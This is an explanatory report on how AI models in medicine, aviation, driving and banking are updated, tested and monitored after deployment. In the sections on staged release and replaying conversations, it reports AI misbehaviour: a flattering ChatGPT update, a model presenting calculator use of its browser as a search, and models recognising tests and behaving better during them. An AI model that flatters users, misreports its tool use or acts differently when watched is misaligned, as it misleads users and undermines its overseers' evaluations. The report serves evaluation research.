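Each abstention counts as a fixed loss, measured on the same scale as prediction errors. Feng proves that the system's expected average loss over the whole period will not exceed this fixed loss plus a chosen margin. The guarantee holds whatever versions the developer proposes. It also holds if using the model changes the population, as long as the population changes by no more than a known amount at each step.

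The guarantee covers only the average loss over the whole period, so the system can do badly for a few months. In the simulations, the loss assigned to abstaining equalled the original model's loss and the margin was 60% of that, so the guarantee allowed an average loss 1.6 times the original's. The method also tracks only one measure of performance, needs true outcomes for a representative sample at every step, and requires someone to see the patients on whom the system abstains.

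In practice, learning to approve did better than its guarantee. On records of intensive care patients from 2009 to 2019, the locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Releasing every retrained version lowered the average loss to 0.075, while learning to approve kept it at about 0.08. Simple repeated testing did equally well on these records, where change was slow. Learning to approve is useful mainly as protection against faster changes. In one simulation, it learned to abstain more often when the population shifted after each approval.

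### Using the same test cases again

New patients with known outcomes are scarce, so makers are tempted to test many updates on the same cases. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated this reuse in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. Four of the six authors worked at the FDA. The simulation started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse, and a developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases. The developer learned only whether each change had passed, and kept making changes in the directions that passed. Ordinary testing approved at least one inferior version 75% of the time. By the end, the test results showed an apparent rise in AUROC of at least 0.02, but on average it had fallen by 0.025.

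The usual correction is to make every test stricter. Each pass or fail can lead the developer to a different next version, so a series of 15 tests must allow for 32,767 possible versions. Dividing a 10% error rate equally among them leaves about 0.0003% for each, and a good update will rarely pass a test that strict.

Feng and colleagues found less conservative corrections for repeated testing. When an update passes, its share of the allowed error rate goes to later tests. A developer can also write down in advance exactly how it would update the model if it ignored the test results. If the real updates resemble the planned ones, the test can be less strict, because the developer has had little opportunity to exploit the test cases. With 800 cases and 15 tests, the usual correction approved two good updates on average, and the best new method approved 5.5. The final models had AUROCs of 0.75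 and 0.80, respectively.

These methods rely on the stored cases still representing current patients, which becomes less true every year. But on a new test set, an updated system may score higher only because the new cases are easier. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), all at the FDA, address this problem with three measurements in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*.

*Learning* is the new version's score minus the old version's score, both on the new test set. *Potential* is the old version's score on the old test set minus its score on the new one. The overall change in measured performance equals learning minus potential. If measured performance rises from 0.6 to 0.8, but the old version also scores 0.8 on the new test set, learning is zero and the whole improvement comes from the change in test cases. *Retention* is the new version's average score on earlier test sets, with more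 weight on recent ones.

The measurements worked as intended in simulations with X-rays from changing groups of patients. In one simulation, the highest measured performance came at the step where the new cases were easiest for the old version. But retention is less suited to detecting bio-creep because, with Burgon and colleagues' weights, the original test set counts for about 10% of the average after four updates and less than 0.5% after ten. A maker should therefore report the score on the original cases separately, at least while the device still serves similar patients.

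### A budget for unlimited updates

Interest in these questions has grown with AI agents that rewrite their own instructions or code. *SGM* (2025) describes a "statistical Gödel machine", which adopts a change to itself only if the evidence meets a statistical standard. To limit the chance of ever adopting a change that doesn't help, the machine divides one error budget among all its decisions.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each successive change a smaller share of such a budget and corrects for how a change can alter the tasks the agent then receives. Its tests also remain valid if someone checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good, which would invalidate an ordinary p-value. The paper states that the separate statistical parts come from published work, but that nobody has proved they are safe in combination.

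Tests of this kind can use an e-value, which works like a gambler's winnings. The tester starts with one unit and bets, case by case, against the hypothesis that the new version is no better. If the hypothesis is true, the bets gain nothing on average, and the chance that the winnings ever reach 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks them. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), testers can multiply e-values from successive rounds and the result stays valid.

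If a budget has to last forever, the shares given to successive updates must shrink towards zero. The tests therefore become ever stricter, and with a fixed amount of data, good updates eventually stop passing. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proves that, for many ways of dividing the budget, a system can't both keep the total risk finite and accept improvements without end.

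More data for each test can ease the conflict, as Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, demonstrate for software agents that analyse studies. One of their agents decides whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the proposed version.
2. Simulate new studies in which the two products are known to differ, under many different conditions.
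3. Count how often the version wrongly declares them equivalent, and calculate an upper confidence limit for that rate.
4. Deploy the version only if the limit is below 4.52% under every condition.

Each update's share of the budget shrinks with the square of its place in the sequence of proposals, including rejected ones. This keeps the chance of ever deploying a version whose error rate is above the limit below 0.5%, however many updates are proposed. Each test uses new simulated studies, so a version can't memorise the answers. The number of studies required grows only slowly, and computers can generate as many as necessary.

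In the experiments, another AI model proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. The drug agent's rate of false findings reached 9.8% without validation but never exceeded 4.5% with it. The validated agent also kept 82% of the power that ideal selection of updates would have given it. A rule that approved any version better at finding true effects sometimes failed badly, letting the rate of mistaken launches reach 82% in a second experiment, which tested decisions about launching new features in a shopping app.

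Medical devices have a similar weakness if a maker tests only for improvement on one measure. *TAME* (2026) compares recent acceptance rules and describes systems that add a separate check for forgetting. One check averages the losses over a small set of tasks, so if an agent completely forgot one task out of 20, the average loss would be only five points.

Sun and colleagues suggest that their procedure could support predetermined change control plans. The procedure would suit devices whose inputs can be simulated faithfully and have a known right answer. For most diagnostic software, nobody can yet be sure that a simulated tumour is as hard to find as a real one, so makers still need data from real patients.

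### Releasing an update in stages

No test before release is perfect, so a careful maker exposes patients to a new version gradually. The first stage is shadow deployment, in which the new version runs on live cases but doctors see only the old version's output. Within hours, staff can see failed inputs, slow responses or a sudden change in the number of alerts. They can also list the patients on whom the two versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 300 of 10,000 patients, experts need to review only those 300 to find out which version is more accurate, because on the rest both versions are right or both are wrong. Staff cannot learn from shadow deployment how doctors will react to the new output, because doctors don't see it.

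In a limited release, a small, randomly chosen group of wards or hospitals uses the new version. Staff can then discover that the new version's wording confuses nurses, or that doctors override its alerts more often. Common harms will show up during the release, but it may miss rare ones. If the new version causes a serious error in one patient in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that the error happens at least once among the first 1,000 patients. For an error in one patient in 10,000, the chance is about 10%. Even if none of the 1,000 patients has a serious error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in 1,000.

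Full release provides enough patients to detect rarer harms and problems in small groups. It also removes the comparison group, unless some sites keep the old version for a while.

At every stage, the hospital needs to be able to return to the previous version. The maker should decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback. A failed input or a doubling of alerts could trigger one within hours, and an alarm on a cumulative sum chart could do so within weeks. The old version has to be ready to run with the current data formats. Ideally, it keeps running in the background after the update, so that staff know how well it performs on current patients before they return to it.

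Stages help only if someone measures the right thing, which OpenAI's small trial of its flattering ChatGPT update did not.

### Replaying past conversations

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 16 June 2026) describes a step OpenAI has since added before any user sees a new model. Engineers take recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information and delete the model's last answer. The unreleased model then writes its own answer, and another AI model checks it for undesirable behaviour, such as lying about having used a tool. The share of answers with such behaviour is used to forecast how often it will occur after release.

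The company tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series. It tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts before seeing the results from real use.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that replay forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) where a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be as low as about 64%. Forecasts from deliberately difficult test prompts, the company's usual method, were right in seven of 13. Across all tracked behaviours, replay forecasts were right 84% of the time.

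The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages would typically have a forecast of about 7 or 15. Some errors were far larger. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A naive forecast that nothing would change did about as well as replay overall, because many rates barely changed between versions. Replay was more accurate when rates changed a lot, and those cases matter most when deciding whether to release.

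Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real service, such as tools that behaved differently. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect copy of the service would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so the company still needs tests aimed at rare and severe failures.

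Replay may also help with a problem specific to advanced language models, which can often recognise a test and may behave better during one. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. It recognised traditional tests almost every time, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The similar rates are encouraging, but they don't prove that a model could never tell a replay from real use. Sun and colleagues have to assume that their agents cannot tell simulated studies from real ones, and their guarantee fails if an agent can.

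Making the test realistic took more work for coding agents, because an agent may call hundreds of tools and letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. They then gave a third model a real session and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. After the imitator got access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

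Outsiders can rarely repeat such tests, because OpenAI and other companies usually can't share private conversations. Using WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, increased the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the results are still useful to an independent evaluator who has no better data.

### Replaying past patients

Replay is easy for a model that reads scans or calculates a risk from a fixed set of inputs, as in the Perth simulation. The scan or blood result doesn't depend on which version reads it, so the comparison is fair, and an ordinary image classifier can't detect that it is being tested.

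Judging the answers is harder than in OpenAI's case, where a grader can often detect from the conversation alone that a chatbot lied about using a tool. A scan and a report aren't enough for a grader to determine that the software missed a cancer, and the recorded outcomes may reflect treatment that the old version's warnings prompted. Even without outcomes, replay is useful for showing which patients would get a different result.

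Medical agents are harder still to evaluate. Suppose the old version sent a patient with a headache home, while the new version requests a brain scan. The record contains no scan. A simulator could generate one, but whether it showed a tumour would depend on the simulator and not the patient, so the result would not show whether the new version was right to request it.

The closest clinical parallel so far is *MedEvoEval* (2026), which tests simulated doctors that can learn from earlier cases. It ran agents with and without memory through the same sequence of 500 records. It also gave 450 earlier records to both the final agent and the version of the agent from that time. Comparing agents on the same records separates the effects of learning from differences between patients. In three of the runs, average scores were lower on the last 100 records than on the first 100, which could mean that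 the agents got worse or that the later cases were harder.

Hospitals also have much less data than OpenAI. Even if a harmful output never appeared in a replay of all 26,864 stays from Michigan's shadow year, it could still occur as often as about once in 9,000 stays.

### How often a system can change

The number of patients with known outcomes limits how often a maker can test a new version properly. Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 10% of patients who have the disease but are equally sensitive overall. To have an 80% chance of showing that the new version's sensitivity is less than five percentage points lower, the maker needs about 250 patients with the disease. A two-point margin requires about 1,550. The table uses figures from Michigan and Perth to show how long it would take to collect that many patients.

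| Source of patients | With the outcome | Five-point margin | Two-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, *C. difficile* infection | 188 a year | 16 months | 8 years |
| Twenty such hospitals | 3,760 a year | 3–4 weeks | 5 months |
| One children's hospital, admissions | 38 a day | 1 week | 6 weeks |

The single hospital therefore can't test even yearly updates to its infection model. The children's hospital could test a new admissions model every week, but only with a generous margin. Ten weekly updates that each lost two points would add up to a 20-point loss, so the maker would also have to compare each version with the original and with the best version so far.

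These figures assume a 5% chance of wrongful approval at every update. If the maker instead limits the chance to 5% over the product's whole life, and divides it among updates as Sun and colleagues do, a five-point margin requires about 300 patients for the first update, 730 for the tenth and 1,030 for the fiftieth. At the fiftieth, the twenty hospitals could test a new version only about every three months. Checking a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the patients would take ten times as long. Tests need fewer patients when the versions being compared disagree less. Reusing test cases with a proper correction also reduces the number of new patients needed, though the cases become outdated.

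Slow outcomes don't reduce the number of patients available each year, but they make the evidence older.

A system can safely change more often if the maker tests a whole range of behaviour once instead of testing each change. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that choose among a fixed set of analyses. They test an imaginary agent that reports a finding whenever any permitted analysis produces one. If its error rate is acceptable, so is that of every real agent restricted to the same analyses, and a supplier can replace the language model without a new test. Similarly, a medical alarm's threshold could change daily between two tested limits if sensitivity is acceptable at the upper limit and the number of false alarms is acceptable at the lower one, as long as the maker keeps checking that both still hold for current patients.

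## Whether aviation, driving and banking need different answers from medicine

The Michigan hospital has too few infections to test even yearly updates to its model. A large bank that screens card payments may confirm thousands of frauds a month, so it could test a new model very often. Aircraft makers may never see one of the accidents they most need to prevent, because those accidents are so rare. A single rule for changing models is therefore unlikely to suit every critical sector.

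Four features of a system seem to matter most: how soon people learn the true outcome, how bad an error is and whether anyone can undo it, whether all copies change at once, and who can order a rollback.

### Aviation: training ends on the ground

Aviation regulators come closest to requiring frozen models. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned AI", which stays the same in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. Under the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the developer tests learned AI as part of the aircraft's design, and the aircraft's ordinary safety programme monitors it in service. The developer may retrain the model on flight data and release a new version, but it has to show that each version is safe. The FAA accepts that this limits how often companies can update their models.

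AI that keeps learning in flight is harder to approve because nobody can qualify every version of it, so the company would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA worries that such a system could perform worse after learning from anomalous or inaccurate information, or after learning something that doesn't apply elsewhere. For example, an aircraft that mostly flies into one airport might learn habits that are wrong at others. The agency treats these systems as a research topic and thinks they may need new regulations, such as rules on active monitoring or recurrent certification.

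The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar position in its first proposed rules for AI, published in November 2025. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an aviation training article, EASA states that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". EASA calls this ban a deliberate boundary that applies "at this stage". Companies would instead train models offline, introduce updates through a controlled and documented process, and monitor the system in service. The proposal also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to the drone website 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*.

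These rules are not yet in force. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency still had to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

Neither regulator will accept a model just because it is frozen. Aviation engineers grade each function from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Under its 2024 guidance, EASA would initially accept machine learning only in functions graded C or lower, and models trained without labelled data only at grade D. It cited limited experience in operation and a lack of agreed methods for meeting the hardest requirements.

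Engineers normally derive the requirements for each component from those for the whole aircraft, then trace the design back to them. Nobody can do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network, and freezing the weights does not explain what they do. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US government report from June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

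In June 2026 EASA also proposed guidance on reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). This is compatible with the ban on learning in flight, since developers can do all of a model's trial-and-error training in a simulator and lock the model before installation.

### Why flying cannot supply the evidence

Simple arithmetic supports the regulators' caution. In aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure is one expected less than once in a billion hours of operation. To show this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, a company would need about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to fly that many. If the company retrained the model, it could not simply assume that the earlier hours still counted.

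For the most dangerous failures, regulators cannot accept weaker evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards, because monitoring would not produce an answer in time. The evidence has to come from design, ground testing and backups that work when the model fails. Monitoring is still useful for smaller faults and early warnings. EASA's 2024 guidance covers data recording for both safety monitoring and accident investigation. EASA (2026), a paper for a regulators' conference, suggests asking every applicant how it will detect drift and declining performance after deployment.

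Aircraft also have to work safely with one another. When two aircraft get too close, their collision avoidance systems tell the pilots how to avoid each other. The newest standard for these systems uses risk models developed through machine learning, according to the FAA. If the systems on 10,000 aircraft each learned from their own flights, there would be about 50 million pairs of different systems, and nobody could test them all. If every aircraft used the same frozen version, testers would only need to check how that version works with itself across many situations.

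The FAA wants to learn from use, but it suggests starting with experimental aircraft and small drones, where mistakes do less harm, before using AI in scheduled passenger flights. Hospitals have no direct equivalent of a flight without passengers, although shadow deployment comes close.

### Driving: one version for many cars

Driving software is generally a periodically updated model. Companies collect recordings from cars on the road, train new software on their own computers and send the same version to many vehicles. A car may adjust small settings by itself, such as when to change gear, but the software that recognises a cyclist stays fixed until the next update.

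In Europe and many other countries, an authority must approve a vehicle's design before the maker can sell it, a process called type approval. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, explained that makers intended to use software updates to add functions such as driver assistance to cars already on the road. These updates could make a car considerably different from the approved design. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which came into force in January 2021, addresses this by requiring makers to have a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, checking and recording every update.

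Suppose a maker wants to change the steering software in a model of car it sold three years ago. Based on descriptions by UL, a testing company, and itemis, a software company, the maker would:

1. identify which cars need the update, using its records of how each one is configured;
2. check that the new software is compatible with the rest of the car;
3. assess whether the change affects the type approval, and get the approval extended if it does;
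4. meet the safety, security and documentation requirements, then install the update in a workshop or over the air.

The records depend on a code, the RXSWIN, which identifies the software relevant to a particular approval. The maker must be able to show at any time which software versions each code covers. Inspectors can read the code from the car, as UL explains, so after a crash they can find out which approved configuration it had. Software that retrained itself would undermine this system, because two cars with the same code could steer differently.

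Like a medical predetermined change control plan, this arrangement lets the maker release some updates without a new approval. But a medical plan lists specific changes and the tests for each, whereas the driving rules depend more on the company having sound procedures for whatever update comes next. That allows for changes nobody foresaw, but it also leaves the maker to judge whether its own update affects the approval, and a maker in a hurry has a reason to decide that it doesn't. The check on type approval might also miss an update that makes a car drive worse within the legal limits, for example by braking slightly later for cyclists.

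### Crash reports and a repair to a whole fleet

The United States has no type approval for cars. Makers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects after sale. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars or driver assistance that controls both steering and speed. Under the June 2025 version, they had five days to report a crash if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Operators of driverless cars also had to report less serious crashes every month. Driver assistance counted as involved if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so companies were not exempt from reporting if the system switched itself off just before impact.

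These crash reports, like incident reports about medical tools, are better for finding faults than for comparing companies or software versions. They leave out the number of miles driven, and a company may report more crashes simply because its cars automatically send it more data.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had to correct a software fault across its whole fleet after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. The pickup was facing backwards behind a tow truck, at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going after the first crash, and the second car hit the pickup a few minutes later. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the towed truck would move. It began sending out corrected software on 20 December and had updated every car by 12 January 2024. In February, a month after the last car was repaired, it filed a recall covering the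 old software on 444 vehicles. A recall is the formal US procedure for correcting a safety defect.

The second crash shows the danger of identical copies, since both cars had the same fault and came upon the same truck. But because the copies were identical, one repair worked for the whole fleet. The last update came 32 days after the crash, whereas the FDA's review of one version of Transpara, the mammogram software, took 153 days. The repair might have taken far longer if the company had needed permission first. However, no outside regulator had to check beforehand that the new software hadn't become worse at something else.

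Waymo could act this fast because a collision is obvious within seconds and the company operates the cars itself. It had recordings from both crashes and did not depend on customers to report them or install the repair.

Road deaths are much harder to learn from than minor collisions because they are rarer. The United States has roughly 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would cover 50 million miles and, at that rate, have fewer than one death a year on average. If an update doubled the risk of a fatal crash, the company could not tell from deaths alone for many years. It has to rely on more common events, such as minor collisions and sudden braking, and on replaying recorded journeys with the new software. These substitutes help only if they rise and fall with serious crashes. An update could reduce minor collisions yet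 make a car worse at spotting pedestrians at night.

### Banking: independent challenge

Banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and which payments to block. In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their main guidance on these models with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

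Under the guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. Validation has three parts. Reviewers examine whether the design, data and assumptions make sense. They compare the model's outputs with what happened. The bank then monitors the model as customers, products and markets change. If performance moves too far from what the bank expected, the bank may recalibrate the model, rebuild it or add an overlay, which is a manual adjustment to the model's output. For example, a bank might raise every predicted default rate by a fifth at the start of a recession.

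The supervisors also expect "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed. The second condition matters because even good reviewers are of little use if nobody has to listen to them. For example, OpenAI's expert testers thought the flattering version of ChatGPT felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

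A bank has to apply the same principles to a model it buys, even if the seller won't reveal the code or training data. It should learn what it can about the design and then monitor the results itself. US hospital groups have instead asked for makers to do more of the monitoring. A large bank can employ its own team of statisticians, which a small rural hospital usually can't.

The guidance is relaxed in one respect, because it lets a bank with an urgent business need use a model before validating it. The bank must tell the people concerned about the model's limits and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This is close to what supporters of lighter approval want for medical AI. It is easier to accept in banking because most errors cost money, and the Federal Reserve defines model risk in terms of "adverse financial consequences". That definition may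 leave out other harms to people, such as a family wrongly refused a mortgage.

The guidance is also not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the supervisors consider too new and fast-changing. The consultancy KPMG (2026) expects the supervisors to ask the public for information on AI models, including generative AI and agents. For now, a bank that lets an agent handle loan applications must largely work out suitable controls itself.

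### How often banks retrain, and what they never learn

The supervisors set no schedule for retraining or validation, leaving each bank to match the timing to the model, its purpose and how often it changes. Practice varies widely, and banks publish little about it. Fraud models tend to need retraining within weeks or months, because criminals change their methods once a bank starts blocking the old ones. Credit models often stay in use for years. FICO Score 8, a common American credit score, came out in 2009, and many lenders were still using it fifteen years later.

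The difference partly reflects how soon a bank can tell whether a prediction was right. Cardholders usually notice fraudulent payments within weeks, and a bank can text them about a suspicious one within seconds. A lender typically has to wait a year or two to find out whether a borrower will repay.

A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose a model predicts that 12% of self-employed applicants will default, when only 6% would, and the bank rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. The bank then rejects all the self-employed applicants and collects no repayment data that could correct the mistake. The model's predictions may look perfectly calibrated for approved borrowers, and retraining on those borrowers' records, however often, would leave the error in place.

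The bank could find the error by lending to 200 of these applicants chosen at random. About 24 would default if the model were right, but only about 12 if the true rate were 6%, and the bank could usually detect that difference. If each loan were $5,000 and the bank recovered nothing from those who defaulted, the test would cost it about $60,000 at the 6% rate, before counting interest from the other borrowers.

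A similar test works for fraud detection. A bank that blocks 10,000 payments a month, averaging $100 each, could let a random 1% of them through. If half of those 100 payments turned out to be fraudulent, the bank would lose about $5,000 and could estimate the share of blocked payments that are genuine to within about ten percentage points.

These are random holdouts, like those researchers have proposed for hospitals, but they are much easier to justify. The bank bears most of the cost, and many participants get a loan they would otherwise have been refused. Some borrowers may still be harmed by a debt they cannot repay, so a bank should keep the loans small.

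### Comparing the systems

The table compares typical systems in each sector, with banking split in two because fraud and credit models differ so much.

| System | When outcomes are known | Worst errors | Do copies change together? | Who can order a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical alerts and diagnosis | Hours to years | Death or lasting injury, usually one patient at a time | Often not, since hospitals install updates at different times | Maker or hospital; regulator can order a recall |
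| Aircraft safety functions | At once, but the worst failures are extremely rare | Hundreds of deaths | Same approved version, installed under control | Maker or aviation authority, which can also ground aircraft |
| Driving software | At once for crashes, but deaths are rare | Deaths, and the same fault in every car | Yes, often within weeks | Maker; regulator can force a recall |
| Card fraud detection | Seconds to months | Money, mostly refundable | Yes, within a bank | Bank |
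| Credit decisions | One to two years, or never | Lost money or a missed loan, partly reversible | Yes, within a bank | Bank, sometimes under pressure from supervisors |

Freezing a model makes most sense when an error could kill many people and is too rare to be found by watching the system in use. It also helps when copies have to work with one another, as collision avoidance systems do. The case for freezing is stronger still if the system's surroundings change slowly. A runway looks much the same from one year to the next, so a model that recognises runways may lose little by being frozen.

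Planned changes suit systems whose surroundings change in ways the maker can describe, and whose outcomes arrive in time to test each version. Much of medical imaging fits this description, and so does recalibrating a credit score. Driving software is harder to classify. Its makers need to respond to situations nobody predicted, such as a truck towed backwards, so a plan that listed every permitted change would be too narrow. A fixed set of tests for any new version, combined with staged release, would work better. Staged release matters more when all copies normally change together, because otherwise one bad update reaches every car before anyone notices the fault.

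Lighter approval followed by continuous evaluation is easiest to defend for systems like fraud detection, where outcomes are plentiful, errors can be refunded and the owner can restore the old model within minutes. Seeing outcomes quickly is much less useful if the owner can't also roll back quickly, since people would only know sooner that the system was failing.

These features vary within sectors as well as between them. The Perth hospital's bed forecast has more in common with a fraud model than with software that sets a radiation dose, and the dose software resembles flight control. An airline's forecast of which spare parts it will need could change weekly without endangering anyone, as long as nobody relied on it to decide whether an aircraft was safe to fly. Rules should therefore depend on what a system does. EASA's proposal already sorts AI by its authority and its effect on safety,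 and the FDA's discussion paper on generative devices sorts functions in much the same way.

### Evidence that does not travel

Aviation's safety record is weak evidence for freezing medical models. Airlines achieved it mostly with conventional software that engineers could trace to written requirements, and they operate in conditions that change less than a hospital's. The Perth model's error in forecasting beds roughly quadrupled while its parameters stayed fixed.

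Waymo's quick repair does not show that a medical company could do the same, because a missed tumour goes unnoticed at first. The hospital holds the records, and the maker may hear about the error a year later or not at all.

Success with frequent retraining in fraud detection is also a poor guide to medicine. Fraud models go out of date quickly because fraudsters adapt to them, whereas tumours do not adapt to diagnostic software. A bank can also spend a few thousand dollars to find out what would have happened if it had not intervened. Hospitals usually cannot get this information, so a retraining schedule that works for a bank could leave a hospital repeatedly training on results that its own treatment has altered.

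Findings from medicine also apply only partly to other sectors. The calibration failures in hospital risk scores came largely from changes in patients, tests and record-keeping, so they are little help in predicting how fast a camera that reads road signs will become less accurate. The carmaker would have to measure that on the road, for each type of sign and in every country where it sells the car.

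## Who monitors, who acts, and how findings could change the rules

Waymo could repair its towed-truck fault within weeks because one company ran the cars, held the recordings and wrote the software. In medicine, hospitals, manufacturers and regulators each have only some of the evidence and some of the power to act on it. A warning has to pass between them before anyone can correct a fault everywhere.

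### One warning from a brain scan

Suppose software looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's queue. It finds 95% of bleeds until a scanner manufacturer updates its machines, and only 90% afterwards. A radiologist still reads every scan, so a miss by the software causes a delay, which can be fatal.

At one hospital, a radiologist finds a bleed in a scan that waited four hours. The hospital has the scan, the software's output and the radiologist's report, and it can switch the software off the same day. But US law requires it to report only some problems. It has to tell the maker when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and it also has to report deaths to the FDA. It doesn't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody.

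Many warnings probably go no further. The radiologist may treat the patient and move on, or call an IT helpdesk that closes the case because the software is running normally. The monthly count of misses is also unlikely to raise alarm. At a hospital that sees 20 bleeds a month, the software's misses rise from an average of one a month to two, but about a quarter of normal months already have two or more.

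If the hospital contacts the maker, the maker has to investigate, and it has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would probably cause one if it happened again. The maker knows which version each customer runs, and it can release a repair, restore the old version or recall the product. But privacy law or a contract may prevent the hospital from sharing the scan. The maker may also conclude that nothing is wrong, because software with a sensitivity of 95% is expected to miss one bleed in 20, and a single miss doesn't prove that it has got worse.

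The FDA receives reports about every maker's products and can order a recall. For certain higher-risk devices, section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also lets it order the maker to collect data after sale. But some tools are largely outside its reach. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed key device requirements for software that supports clinical decisions (Goodman and Morgan, 2026, *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*).

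Suppose 19 other hospitals use the same software and scanners. Each can switch off its own copy, but none has to warn the others. Together the 20 hospitals see 400 bleeds a month, and the number missed rises from 20 to 40, an increase that would almost never happen by chance. If they pooled their counts, they would find the fault within a month. In practice they may hear nothing until the maker accepts the fault and sends a notice. Even then, the notice could go to a purchasing department that doesn't know who uses the software.

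### What practitioners told NIST

Similar problems occur well beyond hospitals. NIST, the US standards institute, held three workshops on monitoring AI after deployment in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It also reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published the results as NIST AI 800-4. They sort monitoring into six categories, which for the brain-scan software would mean asking:

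- functionality: does it still find bleeds?
- operations: do its results arrive in time?
- human factors: do radiologists understand its output and use it sensibly?
- security: can anyone tamper with it?
- compliance: does its use follow the law and the relevant standards?
- large-scale impacts: does it leave patients as a whole better off?

Human factors made up a larger share of workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected these factors.

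Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and often did not know what to measure. Some did not know what to do when they found an anomaly. Hospitals therefore need both an agreed list of measures and somebody who knows whom to call about an anomaly.

Information about failures is scattered. Each incident database uses its own criteria, and participants complained that reporting depends heavily on news coverage, which is unlikely to include a four-hour delay for a patient with a bleed. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises of confidentiality to customers can also prevent sharing.

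Incentives to monitor are also weak. Participants saw little reward for reporting incidents, and one said that customers have no reason to pay extra for monitoring unless they already want it. Another described waiting months for permission to run even low-risk studies. Monitoring also requires computing power, human reviewers and specialists, who are hard to hire. An organisation without enough experts may not notice gaps in its monitoring.

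These findings come from anonymous comments and published papers, so they show which problems exist but not how common they are. Rao and colleagues also focus mainly on generative AI and leave open who should do the monitoring.

### How many hospitals check their models

Surveys suggest that many US hospitals check their predictive models at least occasionally. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with more money, and those that built their own models, were more likely to run these tests. In the 2024 survey, about four in five hospitals that used predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored at least some of their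 models after installing them.

These figures probably make monitoring look better than it is. A hospital that calculated AUROC once, in January, could give the same answer as one that checks calibration every week. The surveys also do not show whether anyone acted on the results.

### Duties in force and duties still to come

The table separates the main legal duties for medical devices from drafts and rules that do not yet apply.

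| Place | In force | Draft or not yet in force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Makers report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days; hospitals report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days | FDA draft guidance of January 2025 |
| European Union | Makers monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents within 15 days, or ten days for a death | AI Act monitoring duties, from 2 August 2028 for medical devices and 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems |
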